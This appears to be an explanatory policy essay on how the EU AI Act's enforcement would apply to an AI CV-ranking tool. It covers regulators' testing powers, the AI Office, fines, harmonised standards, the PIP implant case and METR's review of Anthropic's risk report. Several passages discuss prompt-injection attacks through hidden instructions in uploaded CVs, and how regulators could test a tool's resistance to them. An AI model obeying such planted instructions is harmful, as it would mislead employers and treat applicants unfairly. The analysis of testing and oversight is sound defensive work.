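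As of early December 2026, there may be no notified bodies under the AI Act. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation could not start until the EU and its member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that forecast is right, the first biometric providers will have less than a year to get through an assessment before the rules apply to them in December 2027. Providers of medical devices are better placed, because the amendment lets a body that already works under a Section A product law assess the AI requirements too, if its authority has checked its independence and competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

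### What national authorities can demand after the sale

A market surveillance authority has stronger powers over the hiring tool than anyone had before it was sold. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for its task. It can also obtain the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

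Source code may explain little of the hiring tool's behaviour. The code may be a few thousand lines that assemble a CV and a set of instructions and send them to a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which Article 74 doesn't mention and which the firm may not have if the supplier hosts the model.

Authorities can try an attack without having the parameters. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, allows them to acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and examine them, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. An official could pose as a small employer, open an account, and upload CVs with and without hidden instructions. If the file gives the attack success rate as below 2% but the true rate is 10%, there is only about a 0.2% chance that 100 independent attempts would produce two or fewer successes.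 An afternoon of testing would therefore very probably show that the claim is false. The official would need attacks worth trying, and could get some by first requesting the firm's restricted annex.

An authority has to single out this tool from everything on the market, though. Article 85 lets anyone who believes that a company has infringed the Act complain to the authority, but the applicant in 31st place doesn't know that she has grounds to complain. Most successful attacks on a hiring tool are not reportable incidents either. A body that enforces equality law may notice a pattern first. Under the amended Article 77, it obtains the documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether somebody's rights were infringed, the body can ask that authority to organise technical tests.

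### When the AI Office takes over

The amendment made the Commission's AI Office the only enforcer for two groups of systems. The first are systems that a company or corporate group builds on a general-purpose model it developed. The second are systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The hiring firm licenses its model from someone else, so it stays with its national authority. If the model's developer launched a competing CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, so two products with the same weakness could have different supervisors.

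National authorities still supervise some systems in the same-company group: AI related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

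The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, plus some set out in Article 75a. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff, so an inspector might learn about test runs that the company left out of the technical documentation. The Office can order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it, and keep data that might otherwise be lost. It can also appoint independent experts, so it doesn't have to employ everyone it needs to test systems by attacking them.

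A company under investigation may offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding under Article 75b. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or if the Office's decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to submit to an inspection or correct its answers. Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance.

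It is unclear whether the AI Office will have enough staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Office's powers over general-purpose models began. This figure is only a rough sign of capacity, because the unit's work on those models differs from inspecting hiring software. The amendment promises the Office "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

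### Fines for breaches and for misleading answers

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For most companies, the limit is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. The amendment extended this rule for smaller firms to small mid-caps, the next size category, for the fines in the last two rows of the table. The right-hand column assumes that the hiring firm has a turnover of €8 million.

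| Infringement | General maximum | Hiring firm's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% | €560,000 |
| Breach of a provider's duties, including the duty to resist attack | €15 million or 3% | €240,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €80,000 |

The fine for misleading information applies only to what a firm supplies in reply to a request. It can apply to a flattering average in the firm's file only once the firm hands over the file in such a reply. It doesn't apply to a boast in a sales brochure, though other laws may.

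The maximum fines can give a firm an incentive to lie. Suppose an authority asks about attack tests, and honest figures would prove a breach. A firm that expected the maximum fine in each case would pay €240,000 if it answered honestly and €320,000 if it lied and was caught, so lying would have the lower expected fine whenever the chance of discovery was below 75%. Actual fines should weaken this incentive, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider intent and cooperation, so a firm that reports its own failed test should pay far less than the maximum.

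The rules are slightly unclear about how omissions are treated for companies under the AI Office. Under Article 75a, an informal request must warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers, but only a formal decision must also warn of fines for incomplete answers. Article 75c allows fines for incomplete answers to "a request" of either kind. A cautious inspector who wants a company to disclose every test run would therefore ask by formal decision.

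### What the first harmonised standard covers

An authority's work becomes harder when a provider can rely on a presumption of conformity because, as the European Commission explains, the authority then has to disprove conformity. The only AI Act standard that gives this presumption is EN 18286:2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

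EN 18286 covers the provider's processes. CEN's abstract describes requirements for a quality management system in "organizations that provide AI systems", and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard especially to Article 17. That article requires written procedures for areas such as testing, data management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. A hiring firm that follows the standard should therefore have a procedure for when it runs tests and who signs the results, but its tool could still fail those tests. Resistance to attack falls under the separate, unfinished cybersecurity standard, so the firm gets no presumption of conformity with Article 15 and has to prove its tool's resistance itself.

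CEN-CENELEC's standard changes rather little for an inspector interested in attacks, although its announcement includes the sentence "This standard changes everything." She can check whether the firm followed its own procedures, which is useful, but a well-run company can carefully document a weak test.

Even the presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, is less clear in the Act's wording than it looks. Article 40(1) presumes conformity with Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission also referred only to Articles 9 to 15 when it described the presumption in its request for standards. The July amendment added a sentence to Article 40(2), about standards for joint compliance with the AI Act and product laws, that mentions a presumption for both Sections 2 and 3. The legislators evidently thought a presumption could cover quality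 management, and an authority would gain little by arguing otherwise.

Many companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission rejected it as a basis for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system. A certificate under it therefore gives the hiring firm no presumption of conformity either.

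### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The EU Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the group argues that the public should know who sits on the private committees that write them.

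The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that a standard has legal effect only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the Court's reasoning therefore doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It considers a central role for industry reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Seven Commission officials observe the committee. A full review of the drafts in February 2025 found several problems, including with the level of detail in their technical requirements.

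The reply is fairly convincing about oversight but much less convincing about influence. The Commission acknowledged that it holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each of them. Counting the experts also wouldn't show who drafts the text. An employee whose company pays for the work can attend every meeting, while the Commission concedes that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with the cost and length of the process. Companies that will have to pass an attack test have an interest in making it easy, which is a reason to read the acceptance criteria closely, though it doesn't prove that anyone has weakened them.

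The effort to speed up drafting drew a further objection. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They defended this as exceptional and temporary, and said the full working groups would see each draft before public enquiry. But the working groups received the drafts "for information and final comments", which gave them less influence than writing the drafts themselves.

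### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received the implants. EU law required an outside check, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and audited it repeatedly. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. A French court later convicted PIP's founder.

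Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV had visited the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008 without examining its business records or ordering tests on the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown what PIP was buying.

In *Schmitt* (case C-219/15), the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

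The Court's rule has a weakness as a safeguard against fraud, because the duty to look beyond the documents began only with a warning sign, and a good forger tries to leave none in them. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices partly addressed this by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

Annex VII of the AI Act falls between these two regimes. It requires a notified body to run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, which is more than the old directive required of TÜV. It also requires periodic audits, but it doesn't mention unannounced ones, and it makes further tests during audits optional. A court might interpret the duties in Annex VII differently from those in *Schmitt* because the wording differs. These duties don't apply to the hiring tool, which has no notified body.

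PIP lied, whereas a hiring firm with a misleading file may be honest. In both cases, somebody has to test the product. A laboratory can test a sample of gel from an implant. Testing the hiring tool takes a few hundred CVs, and the test has to be repeated from time to time because new attacks appear.

### What outsiders found inside an AI developer

The best recent example of outsiders checking a developer's claims against internal data comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR examined how Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR access on terms the two had agreed. The review took place outside the Act and did not concern prompt injection.

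*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

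The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so a reader who checked only that number would have found nothing wrong. The sentence left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the company was close to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold".

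According to Brinsa, METR interviewed researchers and saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it was still checking records and explanations, though it saw far more records than the public had.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers outside the company therefore had to trust METR, though METR could at least describe what kinds of evidence were missing and which of its conclusions depended on them.

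An earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but deeper access may well produce conclusions that are better supported and harder for others to verify.

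An authority inspecting the hiring tool would have one clear advantage over METR, because the firm could neither refuse a lawful request nor veto the findings. But the authority's readers might be no better off than METR's, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. An employer could learn that the tool had failed an inspection without seeing the attacks that succeeded.
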